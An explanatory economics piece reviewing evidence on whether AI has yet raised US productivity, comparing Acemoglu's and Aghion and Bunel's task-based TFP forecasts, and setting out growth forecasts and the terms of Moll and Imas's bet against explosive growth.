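Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. This puts Erik Brynjolfsson well ahead in his bet with Robert Gordon, which he wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. He would now win with growth of about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. But a win would not show that AI was responsible, because much of the improvement came before most companies used it.

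Carollo and colleagues, Federal Reserve economists who reviewed the evidence in a staff paper published on 12 November 2026, agree. They found that AI's effect on productivity was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had earlier causes. More companies are using AI, but most still use it lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs also look small and mixed. The clearest effects are on investment and on the prices of things data centres need, such as memory chips. Those prices have risen enough to push up inflation.

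The staff paper reflects the views of its authors, not the Federal Reserve. They did most of the analysis in June, before the release of Astra and Opus 5.5. They expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

Other research from the Federal Reserve system supports this. If AI were already raising productivity, the gain should appear first in the industries that use it most. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compared industries by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends have stayed fairly consistent over time, and a widening gap would be better evidence of an AI effect. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries account for most of the pickup in productivity since late 2022. Industries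 that adopted more AI grew faster, but adoption explained little of the overall change.

Surveys of companies are more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives report gains from AI and expect bigger ones, though the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. Experiments also regularly find that people do particular tasks faster with AI, but Soto and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in a company can cancel these gains.

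The economist Alex Imas reads the data differently. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* at first found no effect in the national productivity figures, but Imas changed position in March 2026 after those figures were revised sharply upward. Furman also sees small signs of AI in the data, but only "if you squint". Both may well be right that AI has begun to have some effect, but the Federal Reserve studies are more convincing about its size, because they look at which industries improved and when, while a rise in the national total could have many causes.

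### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add almost nothing to productivity growth over the next ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times larger. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their assumptions. Acemoglu helps run the centre, but readers can enter their own figures in the comparison.

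The formula is

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share.

It closely resembles the formula behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The profitable share is the part of the exposed work where AI saves companies more than it costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
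| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ so much because several assumptions differ. Aghion and Bunel's figures are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's, and these ratios multiply to about ten. On a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks exposed to AI accounts for nearly half of the gap, and the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable accounts for another third.

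Acemoglu's 23 percent now looks too low for a ten-year forecast. It comes from a study of where it would be worth using computer vision to replace people who inspect things by eye. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, and each improvement makes more tasks worth automating. But the productivity gains measured so far are closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to a dramatic increase.

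With α at one third, output eventually rises 1.5 times as much as TFP. The TFP gains that Acemoglu forecasts would therefore raise growth from 2 percent a year to about 2.1 percent, and those that Aghion and Bunel forecast would raise it to about 3 percent.

Neither could have reached 10 percent with this formula. If AI could help with every task in the economy and always paid for itself, Aghion and Bunel's other two figures would imply a 23 percent rise in TFP over ten years, or about 2 percent a year. The formula covers only savings on work people already do. It leaves out new products and AI discoveries that lead to further growth. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which assumes much larger savings, averages only 2.1 points of TFP a year over six years, according to the Stone Center.

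### What do forecasters expect?

Forecasts of GDP growth are hard to compare because they cover different periods. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's projections and Elon Musk's forecast for 2027, both from September 2026. The longer-term forecasts in the table come from Moll and Imas, who collected several predictions by people in the AI industry before giving their own view.

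| Forecaster | Made in | Period | Growth per year | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve officials | September 2026 | 2027 | 2.4% (median) | Set interest rates; sell no AI |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | 2027 | 4%, or more | Runs SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI |
| Ben Moll and Alex Imas | September 2026 | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% | Have bet money against explosive growth |
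| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Not specified | 10–15% | Heads Anthropic |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Following decade | 30% or more is possible | Runs a fund that invests in AI |
| Sholto Douglas | 2026 | 2030s | Doublings | Works at Anthropic |

The Federal Reserve officials' individual forecasts ranged from 2 to 2.9 percent. Their projections cover only a few years and usually stay close to the recent trend, so they provide little evidence about the 2030s. The CBO's projection of 1.8 percent a year runs to 2036.

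Musk thinks AI could double growth from 2 to 4 percent in 2027, but gave no calculation to support this. The American economy has grown that fast before, by more than 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000 and by around 6 percent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. If growth reaches 4 percent in 2027, a boom in spending could explain it just as well as AI making workers more productive.

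Moll and Imas, who are usually counted among the sceptics, use a baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth. They say it is not a forecast, but it is more than twice the CBO's figure. Ten years of growth at 4 to 5 percent would make the economy about 1.5 to 1.6 times its present size. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent would make it 2.6 to 4 times as large.

All the highest forecasts in the table come from people who work in AI or invest in it. They have a financial reason to expect a boom, but they also know the technology well and see new models before the public does. Moll and Imas suggest another explanation, that people extrapolate from what is around them. An engineer whose own work has sped up enormously may assume that the same will soon be true of builders and nurses. Economists may make the opposite mistake, since their models and data come from a period when growth hardly changed.

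### The terms of Moll's bet

Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in American real GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The country has grown that fast only during the Second World War, when the government put idle workers and factories to use making weapons.

The bet is a good test of Aschenbrenner's and Douglas's predictions, provided the explosion comes by 2033, but a poor test of Amodei's, because Moll and Imas would win even if growth were 10 to 14 percent, which fits Amodei's range. It can't test Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5 percent. They would win even if growth were just under 15 percent in every year from 2027 to 2033, which would leave the average American 2.6 times as rich.
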